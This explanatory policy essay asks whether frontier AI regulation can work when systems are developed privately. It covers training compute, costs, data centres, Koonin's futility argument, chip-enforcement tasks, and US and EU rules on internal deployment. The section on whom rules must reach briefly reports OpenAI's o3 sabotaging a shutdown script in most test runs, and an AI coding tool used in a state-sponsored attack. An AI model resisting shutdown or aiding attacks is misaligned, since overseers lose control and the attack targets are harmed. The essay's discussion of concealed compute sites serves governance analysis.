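# Can regulation of advanced AI work when frontier systems can be developed in private?

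## What building a frontier AI system requires

Several governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A common objection is that if a state, a company or some smaller group can build an equally capable system in private, regulation slows down only the developers who obey it. Defenders of regulation answer that these systems require so many specialised chips, so much electricity and so many skilled people that nobody could build one unnoticed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many chips and how much power a system needs, for how long, and who pays for them. Public estimates of these quantities exist, and many are accurate to within a factor of two or so.

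Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is. A developer produces a frontier model through a training run, a computation that processes a very large amount of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts the data well. Later stages of training adjust the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and completes tasks. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the training run.

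Compute is the computing power that goes into training a model or running it. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. (10²⁶ is ten times as much, which is easy to forget when two figures differ only by one in the exponent.)

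Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which carry out very many multiplications at once. They house these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings or campuses with the power, cooling and cabling to keep the chips working together. Because several makes and generations of chip are in use, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Most of the public numbers come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Its notes to *Largest AI Data Center* explain that it divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two sites with the same figure may differ in how well they train a model.

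A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Lawmakers have mostly picked 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind such thresholds and behind compute governance generally, which means using chips and data centres to observe or restrict AI development. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, so a government can count and withhold them, which it cannot easily do with data or algorithms. The paper also gives AlphaFold 2 as an exception. This model predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a threshold low enough to cover a model of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones.

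### Three situations that the word "private" covers

The most ordinary form of private development is a company building models the public does not see. Every frontier developer has such models at times, at least between the end of a training run and the release, and some models are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts unreleased models among the normal costs of research. The company may also use an unreleased model in its own work, a practice known as internal deployment. Such a company is not hard to find, since its chip supplier, landlord and electricity utility all know where it is, and a regulator with the right powers can order it to answer questions. The difficulties are whether the law gives the regulator those powers and whether the company answers truthfully.

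A state that runs a covert project has a secret budget, borders that keep inspectors out, and staff who may go to prison for talking. Domestic regulation is no obstacle, because the state writes it. The state is hiding the project from other governments, or from a treaty body if a treaty exists.

A non-state group working in secret, whether for money or for a cause, has no territory of its own. It must buy or rent chips from someone else, in some government's territory, and run them on someone else's power grid, unless it can obtain model weights that others have already trained.

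Private development here means development out of public view, whether or not a regulator knows of it. Covert development is the narrower case in which a project's owner hides it from the authority responsible for overseeing it. Most companies develop AI privately but not covertly.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Four numbers fix the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

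An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips in a training run never reach this speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each.

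Take 10,000 H100s. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so they get through about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At that rate a run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasts about 29 days and a run of 10²⁶ about 290. With 100,000 chips the daily total rises to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same two runs take three days and 29 days. (A real cluster ten times as large is a little less than ten times as fast, since more chips have to keep in step.)

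The 40 per cent figure is somewhat generous. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. At 20 per cent, every duration above doubles.

A cluster's electricity use can be estimated from its chip count. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts in Berg and Ho's calculation, or about 1,275 watts per chip, so 10,000 chips need nearly 13 megawatts (MW) at full load. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent, but average consumption in AI data centres is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. These two corrections roughly cancel, so a reasonable estimate of the steady draw is 10 to 13 MW for 10,000 chips and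 100 to 130 MW for 100,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, equate the 6 MW that 5,000 H100s require with the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the smaller cluster uses as much power as about 11,000 homes and the larger one as much as about 110,000.

Because time is one of the four terms, a developer short of chips can run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But other developers' chips and methods improve during a long run, so a project that needs four years to finish one will end up with a model that would have been at the frontier when the run began.

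### The size and cost of actual runs

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Its largest estimate is roughly 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, the mid-2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

These estimates vary in reliability. Meta published the size of Llama and of its training data, so that estimate is close to a direct calculation. For GPT-4, Epoch worked from the hardware and the length of the training run. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders may therefore be guessing at the training compute of even those models that millions of people use every day.

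The table applies the formula to these models and to the two usual thresholds. The last column uses Denain and Wu's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Rent depends only on total chip-hours, so a short run on many chips costs the same as a long run on few.

| Run | Total FLOP | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days | $10–21 million |
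| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 days | 6 days | $22–44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 110 days | 11 days | $40–80 million |
| Higher threshold | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days | $105–210 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 145 days | $0.5–1 billion |

These figures use today's rental prices and don't show what the developers paid. Epoch's estimates, which instead count each training run's share of hardware and energy costs, are in a similar range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts those estimates and finds that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

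According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. If compute kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, which is now more than a year old, the largest training runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is an extrapolation, but the hardware for a run of that size certainly exists.

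The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the useful speed assumed above, the whole site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days and one of Grok 4's size in ten days. Operators normally divide a site of that size among many jobs, and sometimes among several customers, rather than using all of it for one run.

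The order changes slightly when sites are ranked by electrical capacity, because chips differ in how much they compute per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a campus in New Carlisle that Amazon operates for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking could easily be wrong, but the rough scale is unlikely to be. New Carlisle has a capital cost of about $35 billion, and a site of its class takes about two years to build.

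The known sites outside the United States are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in China, had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In theory, either site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

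*Largest AI Data Center* reports that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A cluster of 10,000 chips, which can reach the lower threshold in a month, is about one two-thousandth of that total. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Frontier training requires a facility too large to overlook, but a run can cross a legal threshold without one, so the size of frontier facilities only partly answers the futility objection.

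### Experiments, use and staff

The final training run is only the last, visible stage of the work. Before it, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that turn out badly. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what the final runs of their released models cost. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Their final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of $141 million and 12.3 per cent of $216 million, respectively. At those ratios, a project needs roughly four to ten times the budget of its final run.

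A latecomer might need to spend less. Once the leading companies have shown what works, others can copy it and skip the failed experiments, so they would be expected to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they draw no conclusion because they had data on only three companies, with wide error margins. The question matters for covert projects because most of them would be latecomers. If copying removes most of the cost of experiments, a covert project could achieve much on a budget well below OpenAI's.

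Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and a company with many users needs many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, and split them about evenly between research and serving its users. The other four leading developers each had between about 0.6 million and 1.6 million.

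Anthropic spends an even larger share of its compute budget on work that no customer sees, so in this sense most of what a frontier company does is already private. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

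A covert project avoids the expense of serving the public, but it still has to run the model for its own purposes, and the computing power this takes varies enormously. Scher and Thiergart note that a small model runs on a personal laptop. Thousands of copies of a large model, working around the clock on research or breaking into computer networks, need their own data centre.

Building a frontier system also requires specialists, who are harder to count than chips. A training run across tens of thousands of processors requires engineers who can divide the computation among them, notice when one fails, and restart quickly from a saved copy. It also requires researchers who know which design choices matter at scale. Experience with smaller runs does not automatically carry over to larger ones. Berg and Ho mention that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's early 2025 model, took longer to train and needed far more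 human effort than the company had expected, and they suggest that this was partly because each step required trial runs. More money can speed this work up only to a limited extent. Each additional specialist also makes a project harder to hide, because a previous employer may notice the departure and the specialist may later change their mind about keeping quiet.

### Who can afford each scale

At the low end, building a model of AlphaFold 2's size takes at most about 70,000 chip-hours. That is roughly a hundred H100s running for a month, which would cost $100,000 to $210,000 to rent. A university department could afford that, and so could a small group of private individuals, whom no plausible chip-monitoring system would identify by the size of their order.

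A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $10 million to $21 million in rented compute, and perhaps $50 million to $200 million including the experiments around it. MiniMax and Z.ai operate at about this level, so it is within reach of any well-funded start-up, most large companies, and any state that can get the chips. For a clandestine group, the money is a serious but not an absolute obstacle. Such a group could also train slowly, using 1,000 chips for 290 days and drawing little more than 1 MW. The resulting model would be trained on half the compute of GPT-4. Its capabilities would depend on training methods, which keep improving.

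Building a frontier AI system in secret costs more. MiniMax rents all the computing power for its research from cloud providers, who can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A project that wants to hide this information from cloud providers has to own its chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Buying 10,000 of them costs several hundred million dollars, not including a building or a power connection.

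The full budget for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, including experiments, is about $500 million to $2 billion. Large technology companies, a few dozen governments, and some billionaires could afford that, but nearly all other non-state groups could not. For many of those governments, chips or skilled staff would be harder to get than the money.

Only a handful of companies can afford to keep up at the frontier, along with the richest states if they choose to. On the same ratios, developing a system with a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2 billion to $11 billion in total, and the leading companies have moved past that. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

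Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027. If it pooled its companies' chips and spent the share of national income that it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings, $122 billion to $244 billion a year at today's values, it could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a run of some 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They assume ample political support and no war over Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come from. The machines would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and would outnumber all the AI chips sold in the world up to the end of 2025. A government could not hide the site of such a project, though it could keep the purpose, and perhaps the results, secret for a while.

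## The argument that secret development makes regulation futile

Steven Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can regulate how people use AI but cannot control who develops it. Koonin is a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, and he wrote the working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He does not object to rules on use, such as those for AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, because each government can apply them within its own borders. He thinks governments cannot control development because researchers publish their methods, anyone can buy computing power, and no country can decide what the others build. He complains that people who say "regulate AI" treat use and development as one project, which makes rules on development seem as feasible as rules on use.

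Koonin compares three technologies by how easily an outsider can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, since a state needs enrichment plants or reactors that satellites can photograph, and uranium or plutonium that inspectors can measure. Biological weapons are harder because a good laboratory may be enough to make them. Even so, a company that makes DNA to order can spot a request for a dangerous sequence, and a state that vaccinates its own population before an attack reveals its intentions. He considers AI the hardest to detect because an inspector has nothing to look for. He writes that a determined developer doesn't need an industrial complex because "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice." From outside, a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and the finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds.

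Koonin also doubts that states would want to keep an agreement. AI brings military as well as economic power, so a state that holds back while its rivals continue risks its security. AI also helps oncologists, farmers and software developers, who would press their governments to drop any limit on it. While it lasted, an agreement would restrain the countries that worry him least, because open societies with independent courts would visibly keep their promises while authoritarian states could quietly ignore theirs.

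### Earlier and later versions

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made an early version of the argument in the early 1990s, when he wrote that a law against human-level AI would merely ensure that someone else got it first. Matthew Scherer quotes Vinge in his 2016 law-review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and explains why a regulator might struggle in practice. The major man-made dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution, came from large sites with many workers, so regulators knew who was responsible and where to find them. Scherer thought AI research needed little visible infrastructure. People could contribute from a garage or a dorm room without meeting, and a company that disliked its country's rules could move the work abroad.

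Scherer also recognized that this argument would be weaker if computing power turned out to be crucial. In that case, he wrote, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build the most advanced systems for many years, and regulators can easily identify both. That is roughly what happened. A developer that depends on a $35 billion campus cannot move the campus overseas, although the developer may be able to rent capacity there.

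Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg apply the argument to China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect Beijing to sign an agreement and break it, knowing that American law will make American companies comply. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (The authors disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim, which they then edited.)

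David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, makes a shorter version of this argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his view that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts."

### The argument as premises

These claims fit together as follows:

1. A developer can build dangerously capable AI without leaving signs that an outside authority would notice.
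2. The developers who would hide are the ones who matter most.
3. A rule that misses those developers achieves nothing, or does harm by slowing down only the developers who obey it.

If all these premises are true, rules on development are useless at best. But any of them may be only partly true, which would make the conclusion narrower. For example, if developers can hide small systems but not large ones, the argument applies only to rules on small systems.

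### Whether capable AI leaves a footprint

Much of Koonin's evidence that AI leaves no footprint concerns published research and finished model files. Supporters of compute governance agree that these are hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the long report that Heim and colleagues summarised, rate the ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on four properties:

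| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because large numbers of chips need buildings and power, and quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. It is excludable because the owner of a chip can always disconnect a customer. Time on a chip used by one customer is also unavailable to others, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. Supply was also concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relied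 on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could make.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the same four properties and adds that compute is necessary for frontier AI. The other four depend on this one, because being able to count chips easily would hardly matter if developers could manage without large amounts of compute.

How easily a developer can hide a training run depends on its scale. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, trained on a rented cluster. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. For a fixed amount of training data, compute rises in proportion to a model's size, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on as much data as Meta used would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Renting 10,000 H100s for the 19 days this would take would cost $7 million to $14 million. The run would fall below both of the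 usual legal thresholds, and the cloud provider would notice the size of the order but might not see anything wrong with it. Koonin is right that a regulator could easily miss such a project, but Grok 4 took about 75 times as much compute.

Koonin also writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier development, but elsewhere in the paper he worries that it is concentrated in a few private companies. The cost of frontier training supports the view that it is concentrated.

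He is more convincing when he says that the outside of a data centre does not reveal what happens inside. Sastry and colleagues agree, and add that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 they knew of nobody who had done so with an AI supercomputer. Whether inspectors can tell one kind of computation from another is a difficult technical question. Still, an inspector who finds an ambiguous building can ask what it is for, and Koonin's scale does not allow for that.

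Secret development also gets easier over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Heim and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from having the best model in the world, developers will still need large numbers of chips for as long as more compute keeps producing better models. If any model above some fixed level of capability is dangerous, the price of reaching that level will fall until a small group can afford it.

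### Whom a rule has to reach

The frightening examples that Dodge and Hochberg give all involve models from well-known American companies, which the US government can easily find. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, for most of the work. There is still some reason to think that developers in hiding are the most dangerous, because they escape outside scrutiny and may intend harm.

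Even if covert developers are the most dangerous, a rule that misses them can still reduce the total risk. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a rule halves this chance for the four who obey it. The chance of at least one disaster falls from just under 10 per cent to just under 6. The rule would increase the total risk only if the fifth developer's risk roughly tripled. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a critic has to establish that the rule makes the holdout much more dangerous.

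The calculation doesn't work if a single system would almost certainly do irreversible harm to everyone, no matter who built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty on AI that would surpass humans at every cognitive task, addresses this kind of danger. If four out of five developers held back, the fifth could still build the system, and the rule would only have delayed the harm.

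However, Koonin's argument is mainly about preventing covert projects, the hardest thing to achieve, and delaying them also has some value. Prevention requires governments to keep a project from getting enough chips and from stealing a finished model, but they can delay it just by forcing it to use fewer chips than it would like. With only 1,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years. Governments may also detect a project in time to respond, or deter its owner, who has to weigh the risk of discovery before starting. Deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification also lets honest parties prove that they are complying.

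Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes that inspectors should be able to detect cheating that matters early enough for others to respond, a standard well short of perfect enforcement. He argues that how much remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and neither number came from technical experts. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement will be able to present any conceivable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

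How much a rule handicaps those who obey it depends on what it requires. Keeping safety records may take a developer very little time, whereas a one-year halt delays it by a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the case that concerns Sacks. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn as much from American models and from methods that American companies have already tested. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models for longer would probably not change the true gap.

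Nobody has observed such a slowdown, so these are informed guesses. They apply best to companies that follow American work closely. A covert state project that relied on its own research would lose less from an American slowdown and could catch up faster.

Export controls reverse the asymmetry that Koonin describes, since they restrict the rival and do not rely on its honesty. Dodge and Hochberg strongly favour them and want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, though they admit that present enforcement is leaky. This position is in tension with their claim that compute is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, because a government that can keep chips from a rival can also keep some track of where they go. But checking how a rival uses the chips it already has is much harder than refusing to sell it more, so their scepticism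 on that point is reasonable.

### Three enforcement tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an agreement to limit training runs. It starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be supervised. Building on the proposed superintelligence treaty, it divides enforcement into three tasks. Governments must make sure that new chips go only to supervised sites, find existing chips that their owners have not declared, and stop the operators of supervised sites from running forbidden training.

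Two of these tasks have a crude last resort. If governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production, because only a handful of factories can make them. If inspectors cannot tell what a supervised site is doing, they can cut its power. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback, because nobody can shut down a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect it to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

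They judge that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if the owners don't try to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If an owner does try to hide a site, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the upper end of that range could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The futility argument is therefore most plausible when a state can conceal a site of this size and already has the chips to fill it.

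Success at one task makes the others easier. If every new chip goes to a supervised site, searchers only have to look for chips that left the factory before the agreement began, which become less useful as they age. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on supervised sites and give less attention to the other two tasks.

Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions are provisional. They considered only whether enforcement is technically possible, not whether states would admit inspectors or what would happen after a violation. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single published analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Supervised sites may also be harder to check than they suppose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that some experts think the industry could build useful verification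 into AI hardware in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

### What Koonin recommends instead

Koonin asks governments to admit that they cannot stop others from developing capable AI, and to concentrate instead on influencing who develops it and how well society can withstand its misuse. Under his proposal, frontier developers in the United States would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body inspect them in confidence. The government would strengthen critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, protect model weights from theft, and fund research into how models work internally. It would also treat American leadership at the frontier as a goal in itself.

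Koonin would pursue only narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons or that helps to attack nuclear command systems. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit particular uses if they agreed on what the ban covered and could check one another's compliance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, another Hoover paper, Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further and calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control.

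Some of Koonin's recommendations fit poorly with his argument. American leadership is worth defending only if the frontier is hard to reach, and it would not be hard to reach if a credit card were enough. He considers rules on use workable, but violations of those rules can also be hard to detect, since running a stolen copy of a frontier model is much harder to notice than training one. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on development, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training required, thieves can copy it, and a single user could design a pathogen whose effects spread everywhere.

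The record-keeping duty would miss every covert project abroad and impose some burden on the companies that obey. Koonin supports it anyway because the government would learn what developers in its own country are doing, so he evidently doesn't think a rule must bind everyone to be worth having. His reservation, given in a footnote, is that documentation requirements that sound simple often turn into bureaucracy that accomplishes nothing.

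## Rules for companies that develop models out of public view

Some of what Koonin recommends is already law. Several governments require frontier developers to document their models and to show part of that documentation to officials. Regulators already know where to find these companies, but it is difficult for them to learn what an unreleased model can do while only the developer's staff have used it.

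Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, a company's internal models could pull far ahead of those the public can use, which could concentrate power. It acknowledges that this concentration of power is speculative. But models in internal use have already attacked outside organisations, and many legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model.

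### What a developer must disclose, and when

The United States briefly required companies to report on advanced models even if they had not released them. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, a company had to tell the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also had to describe how it protected the model weights and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

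The European Union's AI Act sets the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Developers allocate compute before a large training run, so they should usually know in advance, and the notice can be due before training ends. If a developer fails to notify the Commission and it learns of the model some other way, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

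Three American states have passed their own laws, all with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

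| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Notice to the authorities | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | None | Company details, every two years | Company details, every year |
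| Reports on internal use | Disputed | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

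The notices in New York and Illinois identify the company, its owners and a contact person, but not its models. A large developer that trains a frontier model in either state without filing a notice faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. California requires no such notice, so a developer there can begin a training run of any size without telling the state.

### Models that stay inside the company

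The state laws distinguish between deploying a model and using it internally. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. It need not publish one for a model that only employees use or that outsiders receive mainly to evaluate. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of deployment.

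Other duties in the three laws do cover internal deployment. A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must address the decision to use a model extensively within the company, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will evade the controls on it. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state can fine it. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, so a company could use a new model internally for most of a quarter before an official read anything about it. In California, the developer may choose another schedule if it is reasonable.

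Most of these duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. The California legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a revenue threshold also exempts companies with no customers, the most private kind of developer, from most of these duties. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and use it internally for years without having to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

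In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to internal deployment at all. Its duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider of a model by developing it and placing it on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It exempts a company's own model from the ordinary duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves, so Recital 97 does not settle the dispute.

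Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use a system's output. In Pistillo's reading, the Act would exempt only work done before any deployment and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

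These arguments are stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. As Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary of the memorandum, the Act mentions putting systems into service but refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and its duties apply to models. Location is also a problem, because an engineer who uses an unreleased model in a developer's Paris office is using it in the Union, but a colleague in San Francisco is not, and most frontier development takes place in the United States. A developer that uses its model only for AI research could also claim the research exemption, although this is the internal use that most worries the Institute for Progress.

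The rules are clearer for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also tell the Commission how they have used the model, including for building or evaluating other models. The Commission therefore learns something about how companies privately develop and use models that eventually reach the market, but it may learn nothing about models that never do.

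### Incidents involving unreleased models in 2026

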